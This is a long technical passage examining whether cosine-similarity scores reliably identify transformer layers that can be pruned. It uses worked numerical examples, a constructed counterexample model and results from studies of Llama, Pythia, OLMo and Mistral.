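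Men and colleagues give a proof along these lines for pre-normalised models with random weights. The length of the stream grows in proportion to the square root of the depth, while the updates don't grow, so the similarity between a layer's input and output approaches 1. The researchers suggest that deep layers may therefore play a small role, and that removing them may do little harm. But a model with random weights hasn't learned anything, so the proof can't show which layers a trained model needs. It does show why late layers could score low whether or not they are useful.

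*Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* (2026), a later version of the study by He and colleagues, reports that attention sublayers look redundant even in randomly initialised models. It attributes this to sparse attention patterns, token vectors that have become too similar, and small attention outputs. The 2024 version followed a 7-billion-parameter model through training and found that attention scored lower than MLPs at every stage. The low scores of attention sublayers therefore come at least partly from the architecture, so the removal tests are better evidence that a trained model can do without these sublayers.

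Srivastava and Kanan (2026) write in *LayerRoPE* that in trained models, the norm of the residual stream often grows by several orders of magnitude between the embeddings and the last layers. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that the stream grows rapidly while the updates grow more slowly, a combination that lowers the score.

Later layers may make up for some of this. Srivastava and Kanan examined 16 models from nine families and found that the learned gains in the normalisation steps tend to increase with depth, especially before the MLPs. In Llama 2 7B, about 99% of the gain entries rise along nearly the same path. They interpret the pattern as a code for each layer's position. A simpler possibility is that larger gains help late MLPs write longer updates into a longer stream. Both explanations could be true, and some decline in the score could remain under either.

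The last layer is an exception to the argument from growth. Men and colleagues report that removing it from Llama 2 7B raised perplexity from 7.6 to 13.4. Removing only its MLP raised perplexity to 12.4, while removing only its attention raised it to 7.65. They suggest that the last MLP works as part of the output step. Gromov and colleagues found that blocks containing the last layer usually had the largest or nearly the largest angular distances, so in this case angular distance correctly identifies the layer as important.

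### A few very large numbers

In the last row of the table, the layer reverses the sign of one of the two entries but scores only 0.0002, because the other entry is so large that it almost entirely determines the vector's direction. Real streams also contain such large values. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found individual values up to 100,000 times larger than others. In Llama 2 7B, these large values occur only in positions 1415 and 2533 of the vector, and only at the starting token and the first full stop or line break.

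The effect is just as strong in a vector of realistic size. Suppose a stream has 4,096 numbers, one of which is 1,000 while the others are all 1 or −1. If a layer flips the sign of the 4,095 small entries and leaves the large one unchanged, the cosine similarity is still 0.992 and the score is 0.008, so the layer would rank among the first candidates for deletion.

Massive activations affect only a few tokens, but other large entries occur throughout a text. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) called them rogue dimensions and found that they dominate similarity measures. In most layers of GPT-2, two different tokens at the first position of a text had an average cosine similarity above 0.99. At other positions the average was 0.62, and in RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, it was 0.56.

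These figures compare different tokens in the same layer, but they also affect how to read the cosine score. If a layer in GPT-2 replaced one first token's vector with another's, the score at that position would usually be below 0.01. At other positions, replacing a vector with an unrelated token's would give a score of about 0.38, though one might expect something near 1. A cosine of 0.9 is therefore a larger change than it seems.

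An obvious correction is to subtract the average vector before comparing. If the average is (100, 0), the change from (100, 1) to (100, −1) becomes a change from (0, 1) to (0, −1), and the score rises from 0.0002 to 2, its maximum. But subtracting the average would also hide the constant part of what a layer writes, even when later layers need it. Sun and colleagues found that massive activations stay largely constant whatever the input, and that the model needs them because they act as fixed bias terms.

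Averaging the score over tokens can also hide a large change to a few of them. A layer that rotates one token in a hundred by 90 degrees and leaves the rest unchanged scores 0.01, the same as a layer that rotates every token by about 8 degrees. The layer where massive activations first appear changes a handful of tokens enormously, but averaging over a long calibration text dilutes that change. Gromov and colleagues measure only the last token, which leaves out the starting token.

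Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that a single entry in the input to one particular MLP controls whether massive activations appear. An earlier layer could in principle switch them on or off by changing that entry, with almost no effect on its own cosine score.

### High similarity in Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás and colleagues compared the residual stream at neighbouring layers of Llama 3.1 70B and found very high cosine similarities throughout, often close to 1. They attribute this to how transformer vectors tend to point in similar directions. Comparing the stream before and after each layer therefore shows little about how the layers differ.

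The first layer's update is nearly at a right angle to the residual stream it is added to. The next few layers mostly strengthen what is already in the stream, and the rest of the first half mostly erases it. Around the middle, the updates switch back to strengthening, at about the same point where their relative norm drops. The drop is sharpest for attention.

In the notation above, a changes from negative to positive at the middle of the model, but this barely affects the cosine score. With b at 0.1, a layer with a = −0.1 scores 0.006 and a layer with a = 0.1 scores 0.004. This small difference makes the later, strengthening layers look slightly less important.

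The researchers skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the output probabilities changed and how much each later layer's update changed relative to the update's length. They found that late layers matter to the prediction but hardly affect one another.

Another version of the experiment skipped the layer only up to a chosen token and measured the effects on later tokens. Skipping layers in the second half then had almost no effect, except for a few at the very top. The late layers seem to adjust the prediction at the current token without preparing much information for later ones. This role is limited, but the model needs it for every token it generates.

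The comparison probably makes the late layers look more important than they are on average. For each layer, the researchers kept the largest change across all tokens and prompts, because a layer might matter only rarely. A layer that drastically changes one prediction in a thousand would therefore rank high. The cosine score has the opposite bias, because averaging nearly hides rare changes. Both rare and typical changes matter to an engineer, because deleting a layer removes it for every token.

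The drop in the second half doesn't occur in every model. In Qwen 3 14B, the relative norm of late updates stays steadier than in the Llama models. Qwen 3 32B uses all its layers, and its early ones matter less than its late ones. Up to about layer 40, its layers seem to work largely independently of what earlier layers wrote at previous tokens.

### Why relative norm is only a partial repair

Relative norm avoids one of these faults, since it is 1 for the layer that doubles the stream and 0 for the layer that does nothing. It also falls less as the stream grows. When the stream doubles in length, an unchanged update loses half its relative norm but three-quarters of its cosine score.

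But the relative norm still falls as the stream grows. In the example with 80 equal updates, it declines from 1 for the first to 0.11 for the last. It doesn't solve the problem of very large entries either. The layer that turns (100, 1) into (100, −1) has a relative norm of 0.02, because the update's length is divided by the length of the whole vector, which is almost entirely due to the large entry. Averaging hides rare changes in the same way.

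A layer with a low relative norm on every token must also have a low cosine score. An update with relative norm r, where r is below 1, can turn the stream by at most the angle whose sine is r, so its cosine score is at most 1 − √(1 − r²). If r is 0.1, the score is at most about 0.005. Switching to relative norm can therefore save a layer from pruning only if the layer mainly lengthens or shortens the stream. This may be why the two measures performed similarly in the pruning tests by Men and colleagues.

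Relative norm can also overstate a layer's importance. If the last layer only doubles the residual stream, its relative norm is 1, even though deleting it would leave the prediction unchanged.

Dividing each update by the length of the final stream would remove the effect of order. All 80 updates in the example would then get the same value, 1/9, because the final stream has length 9. This would show how large each update is relative to the final sum, but not how much a layer changes the input to the next one, which depends on the stream at that point.

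### Designs that control the growth of the stream

Slowing the growth of the stream doesn't necessarily raise the scores of late layers. Layer-Norm Scaling, a method Srivastava and Kanan discuss, multiplies the normalised input of the kth layer by 1/√k. Suppose this shortens the updates in the earlier example by the same factor. The stream's length before the eightieth update is then 2.4, compared with 8.9 without the method. But that update is only 0.11 long, so its cosine score falls from 0.006 to 0.001. Training could change this by giving late layers larger weights.

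Scores don't have to fall as the stream grows, either. If every update is at a right angle to the stream and half its length, each one scores 0.106 at any depth, even though the stream is about 7,500 times its original length after 80 updates. The scores fall only when the updates grow more slowly than the stream.

Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, tie the length of each update directly to the length of the stream. Their design, NAG, first removes the part of a sublayer's output that points along the stream. It then rescales what remains to α × m times the stream's length, where α is a number learned for that sublayer and m is a value between 0 and 1 that depends on the token. In the earlier notation, a is always 0 and b is α × m, so the cosine score of the sublayer at one token is exactly

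1 − 1/√(1 + α²m²).

This removes two of the faults. No sublayer can double the stream's length without changing its direction, and updates with the same α and m get the same score regardless of the stream's length. Relative norm adds no information here, because it equals α × m and, for a single token, always gives the same ranking as cosine similarity.

The score now measures how large a step the model has learned to take at that sublayer, whatever the step's direction. Two sublayers with the same α and m get the same score even if one writes the answer and the other writes something that no later layer uses. The design by itself also doesn't guarantee equal scores across depth. Figliolia and Millidge start training with α at 1/√k for the kth sublayer. If m is 1, these starting values give the same declining scores as the 80 equal updates, and only training can make them more even.

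Their experiments suggest that it does to some extent. They trained models with 18 to 40 layers and 900 million parameters, of which 150 million are active for any one token. In ordinary models, the total angle through which the stream turned grew less and less as they added layers, while with NAG it grew roughly in proportion to depth. In the 18-layer model, the stream was about 120 times shorter with NAG. NAG also reached a lower training loss at every depth, with the largest improvement in the deepest models.

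The step size is available before the sublayer runs, so the model can also use it to skip sublayers with small expected steps, separately for each token. At equal training compute, models that skipped about 20% to 25% of sublayers matched the full-depth baseline. This is a safer use of a geometric score than deleting layers from a finished model, because the models can adapt to the skipping during training.

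LayerRoPE, Srivastava and Kanan's design, takes the opposite approach. It reduces each sublayer's input from the stream and amplifies its output, which gives the stream between 4 and 100 times its usual variance in a 1.3-billion-parameter model. That model reached the loss of a standard pre-normalised one with an estimated 3.4 times less training compute, which shows that a model can work well with a very long stream. Larger updates raise the cosine score but a longer stream lowers it, so the overall effect has to be measured.

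The score needs a new definition for models that have replaced the single stream. In Kimi K3, each layer forms its own weighted average of earlier updates, so one layer's output is no longer the next layer's input. Comparing a layer's input with the next layer's input would mix the effect of the layer with the effect of the new weights. DeepSeek-V4 has several parallel streams, and a layer that moves content between them would look active if the streams were compared one by one but idle if they were added together first.

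## How a layer that changes little can still be indispensable

A model can depend on a layer with a low cosine score, even though a low score is supposed to mean that the model can do without it. Hinostroza and colleagues prove that, for almost any set of labelled texts, it is possible to build a transformer that labels every text correctly but gets every one wrong once its lowest-scoring layer is removed. The result holds even for ordinary transformers with a single residual stream.

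### A model built to defeat the score

Let f be a transformer, f₋ₗ the same transformer without layer l, and Sₗ the cosine score of layer l on a dataset of texts s with labels y. The theorem covers any small ε above zero and any dataset in which no text appears twice. For each such choice there is a transformer with an intermediate layer l for which

- Sₗ = ε, and every other layer scores higher than ε;
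- f(s) = y for every text, but f₋ₗ(s) ≠ y for every text.

The simplest version of the proof needs only three layers and a stream of three numbers. The stream starts at (0, δ, 0), and a second constant, M, sets the size of the large updates. The model predicts class 0 if the first number ends up larger than the second, and class 1 if it is smaller. Class 0 is the correct class for every text.

With δ = 1 and M = 100, layer 1 adds 100 to the third number and layer 2 adds 1 to the first. Layer 3 adds 100 times the first number to the first number itself and subtracts 100 from the third.

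| Stage | Full model | Layer's cosine score | Without layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 1, 0) | | (0, 1, 0) |
| After layer 1 | (0, 1, 100) | 0.990 | (0, 1, 100) |
| After layer 2 | (1, 1, 100) | 0.00005 | |
| After layer 3 | (101, 1, 0) | 0.990 | (0, 1, 0) |
| Answer | Class 0 (right) | | Class 1 (wrong) |

Layer 2 turns the stream by only about half a degree, so pruning by cosine score would remove it first. Increasing M brings that score arbitrarily close to zero, and at M = 1,000 it is 0.0000005.

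Hinostroza and colleagues' explanation has two parts. First, a later layer amplifies the small change into a large one, which they call a snowball effect. Second, some coordinates of the stream don't affect the answer. Layers 1 and 3 get higher scores because they make huge changes to the third coordinate, although the model never uses it to choose a class.

An ignored coordinate is enough for a construction like this, although they write that it also needs amplification. Suppose layer 2 adds 2 to the first number and layer 3 only subtracts 100 from the third. The stream starts at (0, 1, 0) and becomes (0, 1, 100) after layer 1, (2, 1, 100) after layer 2 and (2, 1, 0) after layer 3. Nothing amplifies the 2, yet layer 2 still has by far the lowest score, 0.0002, and without it the model ends at (0, 1, 0) and gives the wrong answer. The score fails here because it compares all three numbers,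 while the answer depends on only the first two. Very large entries in real streams cause the same problem.

### Checking the proof

The written proof contains a slip. Each layer's MLP computes

ReLU(xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For layers 1 and 2, the proof sets both W₁ and W₂ to the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and states that only b₂ has an effect. With those settings, however, the MLP also adds a copy of its input, so each layer doubles the stream before adding its constant. The stream would be (0, 2, 100) after layer 1 and (1, 4, 200) after layer 2. Setting W₂ to zero in both layers gives exactly the layers in the table. The slip does no harm in this example, because even with the doubling, layer 2 has the lowest score and removing it makes the answer wrong.

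A bigger problem is that Hinostroza and colleagues assume each layer normalises the stream after adding its update. Every token has the same vector at each stage, so they can choose a gain and a shift that exactly undo the normalisation. This works for the older transformer design, but pre-normalised models normalise only the copy of the stream that each sublayer reads.

The three-number example, as written, fails in a pre-normalised model with LayerNorm. Unlike RMSNorm, LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries before dividing by their spread. Layers 1 and 2 add constants, so their inputs don't matter. Layer 3 has to read the first number, and whoever builds the model can fit LayerNorm's gain and shift to only one input. Suppose the gain and shift let layer 3 read (1, 1, 100) correctly when layer 2 is present. Removing layer 2 slightly changes the mean and the spread, so layer 3 reads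 the first number as about 0.5 when it is really 0. It multiplies this by 100, the stream ends at about (50, 1, 0), and the model still gives the right answer without layer 2.

This is easy to repair by subtracting the false 0.5 through b₁ and roughly doubling the weight that follows. RMSNorm needs no such correction because it only rescales, so a zero stays zero. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski et al., 2024) lists Qwen2 as using RMSNorm and OLMo as using LayerNorm with no adjustable gain or shift. In a model like OLMo, the whole correction would have to go into W₁ and b₁.

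The full proof handles any number of classes. Each class has its own number in the stream, and layer 2 adds a small signal to the number for the right class. Layer 3 amplifies that signal and also adds a weak signal for a wrong class, so the model picks the wrong class if layer 2 is missing. This version still works under pre-normalisation with LayerNorm, because the misreading raises the numbers for all classes equally and the weak signal still determines the answer. Hinostroza and colleagues note that the proof has a gap when the number of classes is odd, because the signal meant for a wrong class goes to the right class when that is the middle one. Sending each class's wrong signal to the next class in the list would fix this.

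The theorem holds, but the model it describes is very artificial. Each text is a single token whose embedding already identifies the right label, and the layers only hide this information and then restore it. The existence proof rules out any universal guarantee that a layer with a low enough score is safe to delete. It can't show whether, or how often, training produces a low-scoring layer that is unsafe to delete.

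### How much trained models amplify small changes

Hinostroza and colleagues believe that both ingredients arise naturally in trained models, and they describe layer 16 of OLMo as an example of a snowball effect. The layer's low score and the damage from removing it aren't enough to show amplification, because the version of the example in which layer 2 adds 2 has both properties without it. To show a snowball effect, one would have to follow the difference between the intact and pruned runs through the later layers.

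Basu, Basu and Deb (2026) made a similar measurement in *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers*. They slightly disturbed the embeddings of six models with between 117 million and 8 billion parameters, then tracked the length of the resulting difference relative to the length of the stream. Their ratio ρ is the square of this relative length after a layer, divided by its square before the layer. A value below 1 means the relative difference shrank.

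In the constructed model, removing layer 2 causes a relative difference of about 0.01 before layer 3 and about 1 after it, so ρ is about 10,000. The highest ρ in each of the six trained models was between 0.96 and 2.05. Even at 2.05, in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium, the relative difference grew by only 43%. In Mistral 7B, the relative difference shrank in 17 of the 31 steps from one layer to the next. In a separate experiment, Basu and colleagues measured a ρ of 9.4 at the first layer of Llama 2 7B, where the relative difference roughly tripled.

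A layer can have a ratio below 1 without absorbing the difference, because the stream can grow by a larger factor than the difference does. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the stream became about 11 times as long and the difference about 5.5 times as long, so the relative difference halved.

As Basu and colleagues stress, these are also typical values for ordinary inputs, not upper limits. They estimate that in the worst case a single sublayer could amplify a small change by a factor of 300 to 13,000. The hundredfold amplification in the proof is therefore far from typical, but trained weights don't rule it out for a change in exactly the right direction.

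The direction of a change matters a good deal in practice. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated the residual stream at an early layer by a chosen angle, without changing its length, and measured the effect near the top of the model. All rotations by the same angle have the same cosine, so a cosine score can't distinguish between them. Yet the output probabilities were up to about 70 times as sensitive to rotations in some directions as in others.

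They built some directions from pairs of sentences that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". In Gemma 2 9B, turning the stream along the directions for gender and wealth had more effect than turning it along random ones. Mixing two concepts weakened the effect slightly. The curve they fitted implies that an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a turn about 5% larger to have the same effect. This small difference appeared in all six models they tested. They interpret it as a sign that the models suppress noise while protecting meaningful directions.

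The size of the effect also depends on the stream's current value. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues took two prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" in place of "very". They moved the stream after the first layer in small steps from its value for one prompt to its value for the other. The output changed abruptly around the middle and barely changed before or after that. With similar prompts, it changed more evenly. The jumps were sharper in larger models and after more training, and nearly absent in models with random weights.

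A layer's small update may therefore do nothing for one token and change the answer for another near a boundary. But in both studies the researchers chose the changes themselves, so the results don't show how often a real layer's update is small, points in a sensitive direction and carries the stream across a boundary.

### What layers do only together

Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, study real updates by measuring how much one layer's computation depends on what another has written. Let gⱼ(h) be the update that layer j makes when it receives the stream h. For an earlier layer i and a later layer j, the pairwise connected component is

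Uᵢⱼ = gⱼ(h + gᵢ(h)) − gⱼ(h).

This is layer j's update after layer i has run, minus the update it would make if the model skipped layer i. It is zero if layer j ignores what layer i wrote. Running the two layers in every combination gives the same result:

Uᵢⱼ = both − only i − only j + neither.

For layers 2 and 3 of the constructed model, the stream coming in is (0, 1, 100), and the four results are:

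| Layers run | Result |
|---|---|
| Both | (101, 1, 0) |
| Only layer 2 | (1, 1, 100) |
| Only layer 3 | (0, 1, 0) |
| Neither | (0, 1, 100) |

The connected component is (100, 0, 0), the part of layer 3's update that depends on layer 2. Kim and Lim divide its length by the length of the later layer's actual update. Here that update is (100, 0, −100), so the normalised value is 100/141, or 0.71, which reflects the dependence that the cosine score misses.

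With three layers, the calculation also has to remove everything that the pairs explain:

U₁₂₃ = F₁₂₃ − (F₁₂ + F₁₃ + F₂₃) + (F₁ + F₂ + F₃) − F₀,

where F₁₂ is the stream after running only layers 1 and 2, and F₀ is the original stream. Suppose the stream starts at (0, 0, 0), layer 1 adds 2 to the first number, layer 2 adds 3 to the second, and layer 3 multiplies those two numbers and adds the product to the third. All three layers together give (2, 3, 6). If either layer 1 or layer 2 is missing, layer 3 adds nothing. Every pairwise component is zero, but the three-layer component is (0, 0, 6), the whole of layer 3's update.

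If layer 3 instead added the sum of the two numbers, it would depend on each earlier layer separately, so its pairwise components would be (0, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 3), and the three-layer component would be zero.

For any set T of layers, the general formula is

U_T = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |S|) F_S,

where the sum covers every subset S of T, including the empty one, and |S| is the number of layers in S. A set of k layers needs 2ᵏ runs, so Kim and Lim stopped at six layers, which need 64.

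### How dependence grows during training

Kim and Lim applied this to saved versions of seven models from different stages of training. They used groups of two to six adjacent layers and text from Wikipedia. These are the normalised values for four of the models, from the earliest version to the last:

| Model | Two layers | Three layers | Six layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.35 → 0.62 | 0.14 → 0.54 | 0.02 → 0.98 |
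| Pythia 6.9B | 0.30 → 0.54 | 0.11 → 0.54 | 0.02 → 1.40 |
| OLMo 1B | 0.39 → 0.80 | 0.19 → 0.74 | 0.07 → 1.08 |
| Amber 7B | 0.30 → 0.52 | 0.12 → 0.36 | 0.03 → 0.37 |

Dependence increased in all 35 combinations of model and group size. The smallest increase was a factor of 1.62, for pairs of layers in Pythia 1B. In Pythia 1.4B, which the researchers followed more closely, dependence stayed near its starting level until the model had trained on about 2 billion tokens. The first available version of OLMo had already trained on 4 billion tokens, so the table may understate the increase for OLMo.

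For six layers, the component combines 32 versions of the last layer's update with alternating signs, so it can be longer than the real update. A value of 1.40 therefore doesn't mean that 140% of an update depends on the group. Most of the 32 versions come from runs with missing layers, where the stream may look unlike anything the model saw in training. Irregular responses to such inputs could raise the six-layer values, so the two-layer values are easier to interpret.

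To test whether the component matters to the model, Kim and Lim subtracted it from the stream just after the last layer of the group, then ran the remaining layers. For a pair, this keeps layer i's update but replaces layer j's update with the one it would have made without layer i. As a control, they subtracted a random vector of the same length at the same place.

Removing the connected component raised perplexity more than removing the random vector in all 35 combinations. In Pythia 6.9B with three-layer groups, removing the component multiplied perplexity by 809, while removing the random vector doubled it. The gap was narrowest in Amber with four-layer groups, where the factors were 1.1 and 1.04. In Pythia 6.9B, the factor for the component fell to 63 with four-layer groups and rose to 1,472 with five. Because the sizes are so erratic, the consistent direction is more convincing than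 any single figure.

The test is good evidence that the damage doesn't come from the component's length alone. It is weaker evidence that dependence between layers makes the component important, because almost any vector taken from a model's own updates might do more harm than a random one. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that a model can respond less to random directions than to meaningful ones. One of their controls, built from differences between randomly paired activations, would suit this test better.

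### Why neither measure guarantees a safe deletion

Similarity might still be a reasonable guide to which layers a model can do without if layers with similar streams depended little on each other. Kim and Lim checked this with CKA (centred kernel alignment), which is high when two layers arrange a set of tokens in the same pattern. More similar layers tended to depend less on each other in all seven models, with correlations ranging from −0.66 in Pythia 1B to only −0.19 in Pythia 6.9B. CKA compares patterns across many tokens, so this isn't a direct test of the cosine score.

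They then deleted blocks of two, three or four consecutive layers, choosing either the block with the highest similarity or the one with the lowest dependence. Choosing by similarity gave lower perplexity in 14 of 21 comparisons and choosing by dependence in 6, with one tie. Each method sometimes did much worse than the other. In Amber, deleting the two-layer block with the highest similarity raised perplexity from 11.0 to 55.7, while deleting the one with the lowest dependence raised it to 23.8. In Pythia 1B, deleting the two-layer block with the lowest dependence raised perplexity from 30.4 to 233.1, while choosing by similarity raised it to 76.3.

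The Pythia result is possible because the connected component leaves out what a layer contributes by itself. In the version of the constructed model where layer 2 adds 2, removing layer 2 doesn't change any other layer's update. Layer 2's connected components are all zero and its cosine score is 0.0002, but the model gets every answer wrong without it. The late layers of Llama 3.1 70B are a milder case, where the layers hardly affect one another but still matter to the prediction.

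Pairwise dependence can also miss a layer that matters only in combination with several others, like the layers in the multiplication example. Kim and Lim measured only adjacent layers, but Csordás and colleagues found that some layers that build on each other are far apart. They tested this by removing one layer's update from the input of each later layer in turn.

Like attention heads, layers that are safe to delete individually may not be safe to delete together. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of decomposition to the model's loss. If deleting either of two groups of layers alone raises the loss by 0.1, and deleting both raises it by 0.3, the interaction between them is 0.1. The researchers divided four models into groups of mostly two layers and tested deleting every combination of up to six groups, or up to four in the largest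 model, which produced about 53,000 pruned models.

A few groups, usually including the earliest, more than doubled perplexity when deleted alone. Among the rest, deleting two nearby groups together typically did more damage than the sum of the damage from deleting each alone. This extra damage shrank as the groups got farther apart and was close to zero beyond about ten layers. It remained when the researchers replaced each deleted layer with its average update, so it doesn't come only from losing a constant that later layers depend on. In Gemma 3 4B, deleting the four groups that did the least damage individually gave a perplexity 581% higher than deleting the best set of four.

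Hinostroza and colleagues saw a related effect when they deleted eight layers from Mistral 7B, choosing them by their effect on accuracy on maths instructions. Layer 17 was moderately relevant at first but became highly relevant after some later layers were deleted. Accuracy was 22% when they chose all eight layers from the initial ranking, and 44% when they measured relevance again after each deletion. The cosine scores changed much less. Deleting a layer can't change the cosine scores of earlier layers, because their inputs and outputs stay the same, even if the model now depends on them far more.

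## Checking the cosine score against layer removal

To find out how often the cosine score fails in trained models, researchers have to delete layers and compare how much performance drops with the score. An early comparison by Men and colleagues used perplexity and broadly supported the score. Hinostroza and colleagues made a broader comparison using accuracy, then checked whether the conclusions of two earlier studies still held when they repeated those studies with a different score.

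### How the check works

For one model and one dataset, the check has three steps:

1. Run the intact model and compute every layer's cosine score.
2. Delete one layer, test the model, record the change in accuracy and put the layer back. Do the same for every other layer.
3. Compare the scores with the changes in accuracy, both as values and as ranks.

The researcher then repeats all of this on other datasets, because a layer may matter for one task and not for another.

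Here is the third step for an invented model with four layers, where rank 1 is the least important layer:

| Layer | Cosine score | Change in accuracy (points) | Rank by score | Rank by damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | −2 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0.02 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0.03 | −12 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 0.06 | −9 | 4 | 3 |

The correlation between the score and the change in accuracy is −0.63. It is negative because removing a layer with a higher score tends to reduce accuracy more. A correlation near −1 would mean that the score predicts the drop in accuracy very well, and one near 0 would mean that it barely predicts it.

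The score also gets all four ranks wrong, but an engineer who deleted the two lowest-scoring layers would correctly delete A and B. Counting wrong ranks is therefore a harsh test, because a swap between neighbours counts as a failure.

### Weak to moderate agreement in three models

Hinostroza and colleagues ran the check on Pythia, Mistral and OLMo with ten datasets. Four are collections of web text, general instructions, maths instructions and coding instructions. The other six contain questions with a fixed set of possible answers. They include BoolQ and HellaSwag, and in HellaSwag the model picks the most sensible ending for a short passage. The researchers excluded the first two and last two layers of each model. This left 28 layers per model, or 840 combinations of model, dataset and layer.

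| Model | Correlation | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | −0.46 | 21% |
| Mistral | −0.23 | 5% |
| OLMo | −0.15 | 2% |

All three correlations have the expected sign, so the score does carry some information about the damage. In OLMo it carries very little.

The score gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. With 28 layers, a random ranking would be wrong 96.4% of the time. The score got about 52 of the 840 ranks exactly right, compared with 30 expected by chance.

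The researchers also counted the larger errors and found them in 53.6% of cases. How bad this is depends on the cutoff for a large error. A random ranking of 28 layers puts a layer more than five places from its true rank 65% of the time, and more than seven places away 54% of the time. The score would therefore be somewhat better than chance with a cutoff of five places, but no better with a cutoff of seven. The correlations are easier to interpret than either percentage.

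Some of the rank errors come from noise in the accuracy test. Suppose that deleting any one of ten layers leaves accuracy between 61% and 62% on a test of 1,000 questions. The best and worst of those layers differ by at most ten correct answers, so a slightly different set of questions could reorder them. No score could predict those ranks reliably, and an engineer wouldn't need them because deleting any of the ten layers has about the same effect on accuracy.

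The correlations may also understate the agreement, because each one pools all ten datasets. For example, three layers might have scores of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. Deleting them one at a time lowers performance by 1, 2 and 3 points on an easy task, and by 11, 12 and 13 points on a fragile one. The score predicts the damage perfectly within each task, but pooling all six results gives a correlation of only −0.16 between the score and the change in performance, because the score doesn't account for the difference between tasks. Real tasks also differ in this way; Mistral's layers, for instance, were generally less important for MMLU than for BoolQ. Calculating the correlation within each task and then averaging would show how much pooling weakens it.

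Leaving out the outer layers probably lowered the correlations too. The researchers excluded them because they are easily identified as important and would have been clear outliers. In Pythia, the first layer's cosine score is far higher than the others', so including it would have made the score look better. Still, the exclusion is sensible for pruning, because an engineer already knows to keep the first and last layers and wants help choosing among the rest.

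A less obvious problem is that the two measures used different prompts. For the four text collections, the researchers joined examples together until they filled the model's context window (4,096 tokens for Mistral) and averaged the cosine over every token. They measured accuracy on each example separately, counting only whether the model predicted the last token. If a window held 20 examples and a layer turned the stream by 90 degrees at the last token of each one, leaving all other tokens unchanged, its cosine score would be only 0.005, even though accuracy is measured at exactly those last tokens.

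For the question sets, the cosine prompts listed all the options with letters, and the model had to produce a letter. The accuracy test showed the model one option at a time and compared the probabilities of the full answers. A layer that helps match a letter to an option could matter in the first format but not in the second.

These problems all tend to make the agreement look worse than it would in a perfectly matched test. The study is therefore good evidence that the cosine score, as people normally compute it, is a poor guide to the middle layers, but weaker evidence about how well cosine similarity could do on the same prompts and tokens.

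### Layer 16 in OLMo

None of these objections explains the worst case, OLMo's layer 16. Removing it cuts accuracy by 66% on average, even though its cosine score is low. Without it, the model does no better than guessing on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions.

The 66% loss must be a share of the model's accuracy, not percentage points. Three of the ten datasets offer only two possible answers, so even a perfect model that fell to guessing would lose only 50 points on them. A loss this large across ten datasets is also far too big to come from near-ties or a few unlucky questions.

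OLMo's layer 8 is critical as well. In Pythia, layers 17 to 31 look nearly irrelevant by cosine score on the four text collections, but removing some of them does considerable damage, even though Pythia has the strongest correlation of the three models. A moderate correlation describes the layers as a group, but one bad choice can ruin the model when an engineer deletes eight layers.

If an engineer has used the cosine score to make a short list of layers to remove, deleting each one in turn and measuring accuracy will show whether any of them matter despite their score. This takes far fewer runs than testing every layer. It wouldn't catch layers that are safe to delete alone but not together.

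### Whether the same layers matter for every task

Because their cosine scores barely changed from one kind of text to another, He and colleagues concluded that some layers are unimportant whatever the task. Hinostroza and colleagues repeated the analysis and got the same stable picture from the cosine score. When they used the loss of accuracy, it disappeared. These are two of the clearest examples:

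| Layer removed | Change in accuracy on maths instructions | Change in accuracy on coding instructions |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, layer 14 | −41% | −1% |
| Mistral, layer 23 | +25% | −6% |

Removing layer 23 from Mistral makes it better at one task and slightly worse at the other. Layer 31 also became less important for the maths instructions once layer 23 was gone. The researchers speculate that layer 31 normally corrects some of the harm that layer 23 does, which would fit the evidence that later layers often oppose earlier ones.

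They tested the difference statistically by putting both measures on a common scale and calculating how much each layer's importance varied across the datasets. The accuracy measure varied more for nearly every layer. Judging from the test statistics they report, this was true of all 32 layers in Pythia, at least 29 in OLMo and at least 27 in Mistral.

Noise also makes a measure vary more between datasets, so this test alone doesn't prove that the layers' true importance varies. But noise probably isn't the main reason for the variation. When the researchers calculated the accuracy measure for Llama 3 8B with different numbers of examples, the pattern from about 500 examples onwards was close to the one from 3,000.

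Accuracy on the maths and coding datasets measures how often the model correctly predicts the last token of an example. That token may be part of the answer in a worked maths solution or a closing bracket in a program, and the bracket is much easier to predict. The contrast for layer 14 could therefore reflect how the examples end as well as the difference between maths and code.

Ordinary question sets provide better evidence. When the researchers chose eight layers to delete from Llama 3 8B by their effect on MMLU training questions, the model scored 63.0% on the MMLU test, close to its original 65.1%. When they chose the layers with PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense, the MMLU score was 27.8%, barely above guessing. So the layers that the model can lose on PIQA include some that it needs for MMLU.

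By contrast, layers chosen with ARC-Easy, a set of simpler science questions, worked well for most of the other tasks, though not for MMLU or BoolQ. So some layers are expendable for several tasks, as He and colleagues thought, but the cosine score can't show which other tasks need them.

### Whether reasoning needs nearly every layer

When Gromov and colleagues pruned layers from Llama 2 70B, its accuracy on GSM8K and HellaSwag fell immediately, but its accuracy on MMLU held steady until many layers had been removed. They suggested that shallow layers store knowledge and deeper layers do more complicated computations, such as mathematical reasoning.

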